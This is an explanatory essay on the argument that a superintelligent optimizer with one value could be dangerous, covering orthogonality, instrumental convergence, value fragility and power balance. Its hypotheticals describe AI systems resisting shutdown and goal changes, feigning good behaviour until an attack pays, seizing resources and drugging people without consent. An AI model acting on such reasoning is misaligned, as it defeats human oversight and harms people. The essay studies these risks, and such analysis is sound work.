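# Why a superintelligent optimizer with a single value could be dangerous

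## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that an artificial system far more capable than people, and with only one goal, would sacrifice everything else that people value, and that greater ability would make the outcome worse. Their usual example is the paperclip maximizer. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a very powerful system a single top goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The system converts the Earth, then increasing amounts of space, into paperclip factories, and resists every attempt to change its goal.

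The system in this story is neither malicious nor faulty. An incompetent paperclip maximizer would run a factory badly until its owners switched it off, and a somewhat better one might earn them a profit. The system becomes dangerous when it is capable enough to work out that the steel in bridges and the land under farms could also go into paperclips, that its owners will object, and that it can prevent them from interfering. These conclusions are all correct, and its goal gives it no reason not to act on them. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) retell the story in steps. The system makes money by predicting the stock market and builds factories. It then finds that people are a hindrance because they might shut it off, and finally it outwits them.

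### Terms

An *objective*, or goal, is whatever a system makes its choices to bring about or increase. Having a goal here means only that the system persists in pursuing it, and doesn't imply that the system has feelings. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that opposes building superintelligent AI under present methods, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish never eases off out of mercy, and it changes its tactics at once when an opponent blocks a plan.

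A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number saying how good it is. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its objective. Since one action can lead to several different states, an optimizer with a utility function U compares actions by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and the sum runs over every state that might follow. For a paperclip maximizer, U(s) is the number of paperclips in state s. Suppose one plan yields a million paperclips for certain, and another gives an even chance of three million or none. The second plan has an expected utility of 1.5 million, so the system picks it. Because U counts only paperclips, the sum leaves out how either plan affects people.

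A *one-value optimizer* is an optimizer whose objective depends on only one of the many things people care about. A *superintelligence* is a system much more capable than people in nearly every domain. Bostrom's 2003 definition includes scientific creativity and social skills. It excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and corporations, which do many things worse than a single person.

Something has *final value* for a person or system that wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* for one that wants it only as a means to something else. For most people, money has instrumental value and their children's happiness has final value. For the paperclip maximizer, only paperclips have final value. Steel, electricity and its own continued operation have instrumental value, and so do people as long as they help with production.

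### The five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. A system's ability and its goals can vary independently.
2. A capable optimizer takes whatever action best serves its objective.
3. The objective leaves out things that people value.
4. Serving the objective competes with those things for resources or for control.
5. Nobody can stop or correct the system.

If all five hold, the system destroys or uses up the things that its objective leaves out.

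Premise 1 is the *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends a version in which "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which does not include moral insight. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. According to *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the thesis concerns which systems are possible, including kind ones as well as paperclip makers, and not which of them anyone would want to build. Premise 1 therefore denies that any sufficiently intelligent system would also be good, but it does not make disaster likely.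 Some philosophers reject the premise because they expect a superintelligence to see that a goal such as making paperclips is worthless.

Premise 2 is true of optimizers by definition, but a superintelligence might not be an optimizer. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that it would be one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off by their own standard. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies, and an agent without them behaves as if it maximized expected utility. Bostrom sees less pressure toward consistency, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. MIRI's researchers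 argue instead that long projects in an unpredictable world succeed only if whoever runs them keeps returning to the same target after each setback. This is a reason to expect a very capable system to be persistent, but it is weaker support for the idea that the system would maximize one quantity without limit.

Premise 3 concerns *omitted attributes*, the features of the world that people value but the objective does not mention. Such omissions already occur in ordinary engineering. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh observes that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance", although they have many other preferences and would dislike a car that drives very slowly for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* describes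 a household robot that is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat, because its objective includes nutrition but not affection. Kaindl and Ferdigg, who work on specifying software requirements, know of no general method for making a specification complete.

Premise 4 draws on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same means. Bostrom identifies five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Acquiring resources brings an optimizer most directly into competition with people. Matter and energy can serve almost any goal once technology is good enough, and better technology also makes them easier to collect. Even a modest goal may not prevent this competition. Bostrom considers a system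 whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that it has succeeded by checking them again. If checking requires giving up nothing it values, it has a reason to keep acquiring resources for more checks. The thesis covers "a wide range" of goals and situations, so it permits exceptions, and critics dispute whether the shared reasons are strong enough to produce a conflict with people.

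Premise 5 has two parts, a reason to resist correction and the power to do so. Instrumental convergence supplies the reason. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a system with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay switched on, because it can't play chess when it is off. The same reasoning applies to a change of goal. If a paperclip maximizer lets its programmers turn it into a stamp maximizer, it can expect fewer paperclips, so the change is a loss by its present objective. The system's power to resist depends on circumstances outside it. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence might well have no rival. In 2012 he added that other agents of similar strength would complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet understood.

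Greater ability strengthens premises 2, 4 and 5, because a more capable system finds the best action more reliably, has more uses for resources and is harder to stop. It does not affect premises 1 and 3, since an objective omits the same things whether the system pursuing it is weak or strong. Proponents therefore do not expect the problem to shrink as systems improve.

### Three meanings of "single objective"

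People who discuss the argument use "single objective" for three different properties, and only one of them makes premise 3 true.

"Single value" can mean three things. The first is narrow content, where the objective depends on one thing, such as paperclips. The second is a utility function that combines many things into a single score. The third is permanence, where the objective stays the same for as long as the system runs.

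Combination into one number is harmless in itself. Compare two utility functions:

U₁ = paperclips  
U₂ = paperclips + 100,000 × people living good lives

U₁ gives a score of 1,000,000 to a world with a million paperclips and no people, and 1,000 to a world with a thousand paperclips and a hundred people living good lives, so it ranks the empty world higher. U₂ scores the same worlds at 1,000,000 and 10,001,000, so it ranks the inhabited world higher. Both functions return one number, and U₂ could have further terms for friendship, freedom or wild animals. Its weights may still be wrong, since it favors giving up one good life for 100,001 paperclips, but that is a fault in what the function values. Omohundro made a similar point with a robot that has to divide its time between chess and checkers and can use one utility function to weigh the two games against each other. Under a theorem that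 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, a person with wide interests and consistent preferences would also count as maximizing a single number.

Permanence matters because a narrow objective would do less harm if its owners could revise it often. A permanent objective that covered everything people value, in the right proportions, would do no harm. Permanence therefore bears on premise 5, and narrow content on premise 3. The two are connected because an optimizer has an instrumental reason to protect its present goals, so its objective may become permanent even if its designers planned to revise it. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define a fixed, known objective and the machine pursues it. He regards this as the field's basic mistake, and he would have machines remain uncertain about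 what people want and keep learning it from their behavior.

"Narrow" refers to what an objective leaves out, however many goals it contains. In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a system that maximizes tiny titanium cubes with one that has a thousand strange goals. They expect both to leave a universe without happiness, because neither objective includes it. They are almost as pessimistic about a system with one real human value. If it valued only pleasure, it might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain able to feel pleasure, which they would consider a tragedy compared with the varied lives that could have existed instead.

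### How the argument developed

Bostrom's 2003 paper presented the paperclip maximizer as the result of a mistake and proposed giving the first superintelligence a philanthropic top goal instead. He argued that this goal would last because a system that cares about people would not choose to stop caring, just as a paperclip maximizer would not choose to stop valuing paperclips. He also warned of a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that looks good to its makers but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

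In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. He used a chess robot as his example because it seems harmless. In his account, the robot will resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom later adopted the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do so.

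In *Value is Fragile* (2009), MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all human values but no boredom, the dislike of repetition. It would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He concluded that losing a single component of human value can remove nearly all the worth of the future, a claim now known as *value fragility*. This makes premise 3 much easier to satisfy, because an objective can then be almost complete and still lead to disaster.

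Bostrom's 2012 paper stated orthogonality and instrumental convergence as separate theses, so that a critic could accept one and deny the other. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) gave the argument a mathematical form. He wrote that when a system optimizes over many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those others. Similarly, a factory manager whose bonus depends only on output will cut maintenance as far as possible if each cut allows a little more production. The result doesn't always hold, because it depends on how the variables trade off against each other, but later authors have proved it under particular conditions.

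These versions assume that designers choose an objective and the system pursues exactly that. Yudkowsky and Soares abandoned this assumption in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, they reason that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its outputs look right, rather than writing goals into it. This can leave the system with preferences that matched the training targets only under training conditions. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar was a useful source of energy, and people went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. On this view the harm still requires no malice, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, although most of them wish orangutans well.

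The restatement changes the basis for premise 3. In the earlier versions, an objective omits something because its designers forgot it or could not express it. MIRI's researchers now think developers are very far from being able to give a superintelligence any chosen goal, even a badly worded one, and expect it to end up with aims nobody selected. MIRI's leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not soon intervene aggressively. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls the book the closest thing to a canonical case for that conclusion, but objects that it offers little evidence.

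## A person left with one value, and a person missing one

A very capable mind with only one goal is hard to picture, because every clever person we have met cared about more than one thing. We can picture one by starting with an ordinary person and taking values away.

### A doctor who cares only about pain scores

Imagine a well-trained, charming doctor whose hospital asks patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. She wants those ratings to be low, but she also wants to tell the truth, keep her friends and respect her patients' decisions. Suppose she suddenly loses every final value except the wish for low pain ratings, while her intelligence, knowledge and charm stay the same.

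If a doctor were left with only one value, lowering her patients' pain scores, nobody would notice at first. She would diagnose carefully because untreated illness hurts, be warm because relaxed patients report less pain, and follow the rules because a suspended doctor can't treat anyone. But she would value honesty, friendship and consent only as ways to lower the scores, and she would drop each of them when it stopped helping.

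She tells a man the truth about his tumor if the news will persuade him to accept a treatment that relieves his pain. If he is comfortable and the news would only make him tense, she tells him the scan was clear. She also falsifies the drug records if the pharmacy would otherwise question how much morphine she orders.

Her oldest friend at the hospital is an anesthesiologist who sees her patients first. She remembers his birthday and listens to his troubles. When he moves to a job where he can't help her, she stops answering his calls.

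She asks permission before treating patients because those who feel ignored complain, and complaints could get her fired. An elderly woman refuses a strong sedative because she wants to be awake when her daughter visits. An ordinary doctor would be sorry about the woman's pain but withhold the drug, while this doctor adds it to the drip if she is confident that nobody will check.

She also gives no weight to patients' other wishes. A pianist would rather have sore hands than numb ones, and a retired man wants to keep climbing hills although his knees ache afterwards. The scores include the soreness and the aching but not the playing or the climbing, so she steers the pianist toward numbness and the retired man toward rest. Her reason to keep patients alive also depends on how the hospital combines their scores. Suppose it averages the scores of living patients. If three patients report 8,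 3 and 1, the average is 4, and it falls to 2 if the first of them dies.

She would do any of this even for a small gain. Suppose the ward's average score is 3.01 if she is honest and 3.00, which is slightly better, if she lies to forty patients. An ordinary doctor would think the difference far too small to justify the lies. A doctor with one value has nothing to weigh against it, so she would lie.

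Even if the one remaining value were nobler, it would not protect the others. A doctor who cared only about finding the truth might prefer autopsies to examinations, because autopsies settle a diagnosis more reliably. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that loved only symmetry, truth or beauty would have no reason to keep people healthy, happy and free.

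The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the same changes in a machine in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence). He argues that algorithms designed to maximize an objective by any means turn innocent aims into ruthless ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He exempts systems that learn by imitating people, since those people are not ruthless, but he doubts that imitation alone can produce a superintelligence.

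### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The analogy holds best on the difference between understanding what people value, which is a skill, and caring about it, which is a motive. A person could in principle lose the motive and keep the skill. The doctor understands her patients' values as well as she ever did. She can tell which of them hate being deceived, and she uses that knowledge to choose lies they will believe. Her charm makes her more dangerous because patients trust her.

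Byrnes tries to explain why most people don't behave like this in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He credits a brain signal he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when someone they are paying attention to seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. The signal also fires when they imagine what a friend or hero would think, so they take pride in following a rule even when nobody is watching. A robot whose owner secretly rewarded it for following rules would instead learn to want its owner to notice it following them. Byrnes hypothesizes that a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce the human signal.

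If Byrnes is right, approval supports even plans that look purely practical. He thinks an 18-year-old who hopes to be a doctor in 15 years takes a chemistry class now mainly because doing so already brings pride. The doctor with one value doesn't need that encouragement. She will start a ten-year plan that her colleagues would find repellent if it eventually leads to lower scores. She also won't want her old values back. People often want candy and wish they didn't, and Byrnes thinks such wishes come mostly from Approval Reward. Without Approval Reward, examining her desires would only show her how to satisfy them better.

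The analogy is weaker when it comes to how much harm the doctor can do. She gets tired. Her goal is also easier to satisfy than a paperclip maximizer's, because a pain score can't fall below zero. Once all her patients report zero, she has little left to gain, although she could still look for more patients or, like Bostrom's system with its 32 paperclips, keep checking their scores. She also needs nurses and pharmacists to carry out her orders, and colleagues, families or the police could stop her. A superintelligence would not tire, its objective might have no upper limit, and if premise 5 is true, nobody could stop it.

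The doctor example also can't show that any real AI system has a single value. It assumes that she has only one, so it illustrates what follows from premise 3 but doesn't support the premise. No real person is quite like her, since even a very callous person still wants food, comfort and status.

### A mind that lacks only boredom

The mind in *Value is Fragile* that lacks only boredom, and so repeats one excellent experience forever, has lost much less than the doctor. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which Yudkowsky wrote earlier the same month, explains what he means by boredom. He thinks nobody should get bored with breathing or the laws of physics, although both are repetitive, but playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time should be boring, even if the pixels change color. As a rough rule, he thinks an activity stays interesting while it teaches us something new.

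An intelligent agent has to try new methods to find better ones, but Yudkowsky argues that this gives novelty only instrumental value. A paperclip maximizer would search hard for better methods at first, when the gains are large. As improvements became rarer, it would search less and spend more time using the best method it had found. People want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the same online supplement, denies that every advanced mind would share this taste.

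He imagines an alien civilization in which everybody plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they have found, while unconscious machines look for a better one. Small differences in what counts as repetition could also matter. If aliens thought that changing the shade of a pixel made a new game, their lives would look monotonous to us. If they got bored much more easily than we do, they might look at one day in one human life and ignore the rest.

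*Value is Fragile* describes two other minds, each missing one value. One wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The other makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the second mind is possible, and that only some omissions would destroy all value. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would be worst.

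Readers immediately disputed the inclusion of boredom. One commenter pointed out that many people are content to succeed in the same way year after year, and buy a new car for status rather than for anything they will learn from it. Another observed that some people still enjoy Mario Kart after playing it thousands of times. A third answered that even these people's lives vary from year to year, and they would find complete repetition unbearable. This is probably true, but people clearly differ in how much novelty they want, which makes it harder to argue that a good future needs any particular amount.

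### Why losing one value and keeping one are different claims

The doctor illustrates the claim that an optimizer with one value will sacrifice the others. The five premises are enough to support this claim, because the other values are missing from the objective and conflict with it. The mind Yudkowsky describes illustrates a stronger claim, that an optimizer with nearly every human value can still produce a future worth almost nothing. The stronger claim holds only if the worth of the other values depends on the missing one.

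Suppose ten things make a future good, and each is scored from 0 to 1. If a future's worth is the sum of the scores, the best possible future is worth 10. An optimizer that ignores one of the ten can still achieve 9, while an optimizer that cares about only one may achieve no more than 1. If the worth is instead the product of the scores, a single zero makes the future worth zero, and having nine of the values is then no better than having one. Value fragility requires at least some human values to work like the factors in this product.

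Consciousness is the most plausible example of a value whose loss would make the future worthless. If nobody experiences anything, it is hard to see what friendship or discovery would be worth. Boredom is a less convincing example. A future that repeated one magnificent day forever would lack something important, but most people would probably prefer it to an empty universe, and anyone who thinks only pleasure matters would call it excellent.

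Another weakness of the boredom example is that a mind lacking only boredom would still have sympathy and respect for other people's choices. Most people would object to living the same day forever, and this mind would care about their objections. It might repeat its own favorite experience and leave everyone else alone. It would fill the universe with repetition only if it also lacked respect for others' wishes, or if nobody else were around.

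The claim about keeping only one value is therefore much easier to defend, and Yudkowsky now relies less on the claim about losing one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) as saying that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis". Yudkowsky's reason is that current methods are too crude to produce an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music. He expects an AI whose goals match ours only roughly, and only in training.

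### Would other people's values be good enough?

Yudkowsky has at times suggested that value is fragile to many kinds of small error, not only to the loss of a whole value. He wrote that if someone had an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value an AI created from it would fall rapidly. His examples give this claim limited support because the slight differences they describe are of rather specific kinds, a point by the researcher Katja Grace that Carlsmith notes in an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism* (2024).

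The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has found is *extremal Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree about the choices people usually face but disagree somewhere in the much larger range of possibilities that a powerful optimizer searches. If one set is slightly wrong, the future that scores highest on it could be no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it needs to explain when and why the two sets disagree, and mathematical models answer this only under particular assumptions.

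He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on a similar pattern in human morality. Under most moral systems, we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but the systems diverge when taken to extremes. Alexander compares them to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a route and then separate. At its extreme, utilitarianism might require us to fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might require us to spend all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

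Carlsmith argues that the same reasoning applies to people as much as to machines. Several of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would ruin the future if they controlled it. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. But given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss and the negative utilitarians for an empty one. Purely selfish people conflict more directly, because each wants good things for themselves. Even one person's values can change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. If every small difference in values is ruinous, each person can trust only their present self with the future.

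Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this, but Carlsmith argues that anyone who finds it absurd has to explain why differences between people are less dangerous than differences between people and AI systems. One possible answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defense. Yudkowsky expects an AI's goals to wander because reality corrects false beliefs but not ultimate aims. The same seems true of human aims, at least if there are no objective moral facts to guide reflection.

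Another answer is that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from one another. Carlsmith accepts this, and thinks many people with absolute power would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. But this answer makes value fragility a question of degree. If the future can be good despite the differences between Bob's and Sally's values, it can be good despite some errors, and some AI systems' values might be close enough to ours too.

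Carlsmith has since distinguished several claims that people conflate as "value fragility". "Considered values" here means the values someone would endorse after ideal reflection.

- **Value fragility:** if two agents have slightly different considered values, a future that one of them optimizes intensely will be worth little to the other.
- **Non-convergent reflection:** two agents with slightly different desires and convictions will still have somewhat different values after reflection.
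- **Real-world divergence:** both of these claims are true, so people as they actually are would find little worth in each other's ideal futures.
- **Multipolar value fragility:** a future that many agents optimize intensely will be worth little to anyone whose exact values none of them shares.

Value fragility can be true even if most people would reach the same values on reflection. People might also never fully agree and still be happy with each other's ideal futures. How intensely an agent optimizes matters more when the values are similar. A paperclip maximizer produces little that people want even if it optimizes weakly, whereas two similar ideas of helpfulness lead to similar actions until someone pursues them to extremes.

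Carlsmith also distinguishes goals about the distant future from rules about how to act. He grants, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term goals are ruinous under extreme optimization, but he thinks rules tolerate more error. For example, Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical action would be dishonest. If we trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, this disagreement is only a weak reason to distrust Bob. Similarly, recognizing a picture of a cat requires a less exact idea of cats than creating the most catlike picture possible.

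The pain-score doctor would be much safer if she also refused to treat anyone without consent, even if her idea of consent were slightly odd. She might still look for ways around the rule, such as misleading patients into agreeing to anything she proposed, or break it when the gain was large enough. Carlsmith regards both problems as serious, but they are different from the problem of giving her exactly the right goals.

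### One dominant system or many competing ones

These differences between people rarely lead to disaster because nobody has enough power to impose their ideal future on everyone else. Laws, rivals and shared norms limit what each person can do, so we don't need our neighbors to have values that would be safe in a superintelligent dictator. For this reason, Carlsmith suggests treating AI alignment partly as a problem about the balance of power. Value fragility is therefore most dangerous when premise 5 is true, and it gives us reason to worry about anyone with unchecked power, including a person whose values seem good.

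If slight differences in goals matter so much, a struggle for power could also become more likely. A future that people optimized would look nearly worthless to an AI whose goals differed slightly from theirs, just as the AI's ideal future would to people. The AI would then have more to gain by taking control. Carlsmith thinks credible promises to share power could reduce this incentive.

Whether many competing AI systems would be safe, even if one dominant system would not, depends on what the systems value. If three doctors ran a hospital, and one valued only low pain scores, another only short waiting lists and the third only low costs, they would block some of one another's worst plans, and patients might do better than under any one of them alone. But none of them would defend a patient's right to refuse treatment, and a bargain among them need not take patients' wishes into account.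 Carlsmith makes the same point with an ecosystem of staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers, which might be better than a universe of paperclips without being good for people.

Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to make deals with each other and exclude people, who would have almost nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves. Carlsmith questions some details but agrees that people should expect poor treatment if indifferent agents hold nearly all the power. He thinks agents with good values need enough power to protect themselves, which is much less than complete control.

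A reader of his essay objected to the broader idea that every powerful newcomer with different values makes our situation worse. If that were true, population growth would be bad for each of us, because every new person reduces everyone else's share of power. The reader doubted that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader also wasn't worried by a world of 80 billion agents with human-level ability, 90 percent of them AI systems, unless those systems were warlike, remained outside human culture or united against people.

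The comparison works only while the newcomers gain more from cooperation than from force. New people usually benefit their neighbors because they have to trade and cooperate to get what they want. AI systems with roughly human abilities might also have to trade and cooperate, but systems far more capable than people might be able to achieve their goals by force.

Competition among the people who control AI raises similar questions. In an interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that every member of a coalition of democracies is unlikely to do so. He favors a multinational project to build advanced AI over one run by the United States alone, mainly because he thinks it would be safer.

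### Are most futures either excellent or worthless?

If a good future requires almost exactly the right values, futures should fall into two groups, the near-best and the nearly worthless. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this view Dichotomy and argues against it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Forethought points out that a permanent dictator might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between, so it is not obvious why the results would fall into only two groups.

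One defense of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization would keep improving until it was close to the best possible. Forethought replies that powerful people might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so that they never change their minds. Very rich people may run out of selfish ways to spend their money, but they could devote the rest to a mistaken cause, such as building endless temples to their god.

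Another defense is that a future can only be so good, and most surviving civilizations would come close to that limit. A hundred billion happy, free people living in peace may already seem to have most of what anyone could want. Forethought's main difficulty with this view is suffering. Making a hellish future ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, so bad futures could still vary enormously even if there is a limit to how good a future can be.

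The defense most similar to value fragility is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than almost all other likely ones. Forethought's more precise version is that other positive uses would, on average, produce less than a thousandth as much value as the best. Forethought is undecided on whether this is true, and the evidence is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, which suggests that a few experiences might be worth far more than the rest. But perceived brightness and loudness increase much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and if pleasure works the same way, extreme differences may be rare.

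It does reject one common argument for this defense, that most future uses of matter will be worthless because most possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Most arrangements of matter aren't working cars either, but General Motors still makes cars that work. This is a good reply when the people or systems in charge are trying to produce something valuable, as General Motors tries to make cars. It is weaker for a one-value optimizer, which isn't trying to produce the things its objective leaves out.

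Forethought objects more generally that different groups may divide up the resources of the future. If groups with excellent values controlled 30 percent and the rest produced nothing of value, the future would be worth about 30 percent of the best possible one. This would hold even if only the very best uses of resources had much value. The future would be worth less if the other groups created suffering, and dividing the resources would not help if no group had good enough values.

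If intermediate futures are possible, preventing extinction by any means can be a mistake. Forethought imagines a strong world government that would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from terrorism this century, but would also make society permanently more authoritarian and reduce the value of the future by 5 percent. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99, and accepting it has 95. The figures are invented, but they show how concentrating power to prevent one disaster could do more harm than it prevents. Forethought thinks advanced AI could make this century's distribution of power permanent, and recommends that no single country or company dominate the institutions that govern it.

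## Why such a system might kill people, keep them or use them

If the five premises hold, a one-value optimizer sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. It might kill people, employ them for centuries, or keep them alive in a condition they would hate. Its choice depends on how many resources people consume, how much they can harm or help it, and whether its objective requires them.

### What people are to an optimizer

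People use land, food and energy that the system could use for something else. Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the system could kill everyone indirectly. If it surrounded the Sun with machinery to collect all the light, the Earth would freeze.

People can also interfere. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make a million paperclips if nobody stops it, but there is a 10 percent chance that its owners will switch it off before it makes any. That risk lowers its expected total by 100,000, to 900,000, so it has a reason to remove the risk if doing so would lower the total by less than that. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that human power to intervene similarly lowers a system's expected success at almost any goal that takes time to achieve. The argument assumes that the system treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect people to catch its mistakes.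 A system that was unsure of its goal might want people to remain able to switch it off.

Killing the owners is only one way to avoid this loss. The system could also behave so well that they never want to switch it off, make itself too useful to lose, or influence the few people who control the switch. If an attack had a one-in-five chance of failing and ending the system, the expected loss would be 200,000 paperclips, twice the expected loss the attack was meant to prevent. The system would then cooperate, and its good behavior would show only that an attack was too risky at the time. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another with a different objective, so they remain a threat even after they lose control of the first.

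The system may also keep people alive because they are useful workers, but only until something else does the work better. Farmers fed and stabled their plow horses until tractors became cheaper. Bostrom imagines a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which finds that it can calculate the most digits by promoting human welfare. It would change its behavior as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

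This danger disappears if the objective itself requires people, because then nothing more efficient can replace them. But an objective can mention people without requiring them. For example, a world without people would perfectly satisfy an objective to minimize human suffering. Even an objective that requires people protects only the features of their lives that it includes.

### People kept for their pleasure

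In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. The system would keep people alive and protect them from disease and accidents, because only living people can feel pleasure.

Suppose the system maximizes the total of everyone's pleasure, with each person scored from 0 to 10, and a good ordinary life averages 6. Improving someone's health, job and marriage might raise their score to 7 or 8, with setbacks along the way. A drip of a drug that keeps them at 10 raises it more, and immediately. The system also has a reason to stop people leaving, because they might unplug the drip and fall back to 6, and its objective doesn't count their consent.

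A real dopamine drip would fail, because dopamine in the bloodstream doesn't reach the brain, and neuroscientists associate the chemical more with wanting things than with enjoying them. A superintelligence would know this and use a better method. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected that a machine that intelligent would also recognize the plan as a mistake.

People on the drip lose the power to choose, since the system prevents any choice that would lower their pleasure. They achieve nothing, and they lose contact with reality, including with each other. A mother on the drip doesn't know whether her child is alive, and her score would be the same either way. The system needs control of her body rather than her land or energy, and she can't look for her child while she is on the drip.

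The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar case in 1974 to argue that we want more than pleasant experiences. He imagined a machine that could give us any experience we liked while we floated in a tank, and thought we would have good reasons not to plug in for life. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, uses a variation of this machine to argue against people who want a superintelligence to maximize pleasure. Refusing to plug in doesn't prove that we want more than pleasure, since people may distrust the machine or prefer the life they are used to. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would also see nothing wrong with the drip. But Marcus's computer would also connect people who refuse, and even someone who would gladly accept can object to that.

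A system that keeps people alive might not keep their whole bodies. An adult body uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. If energy is scarce and the objective counts pleasure in human brains, the system could score five times as high by using 100 watts to sustain five separate brains instead of one whole person, ignoring the power needed for life-support machinery. How much of a person survives therefore depends on how the objective defines a human being.

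### People kept because they are interesting

In 2023, Elon Musk proposed a different objective for AI. He wanted his new company, xAI, to build a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe, and he expected it to be on our side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into it, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a system with good values could flip into its opposite.

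The blogger Scott Alexander discusses these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He likes the spirit of the plan but thinks it would end badly even if xAI succeeded. He compares the system's curiosity about humans to scientists' curiosity about fruit flies, which rarely benefits the flies. A curious system has no reason to prefer happy subjects. It might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats, but after seeing the results they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

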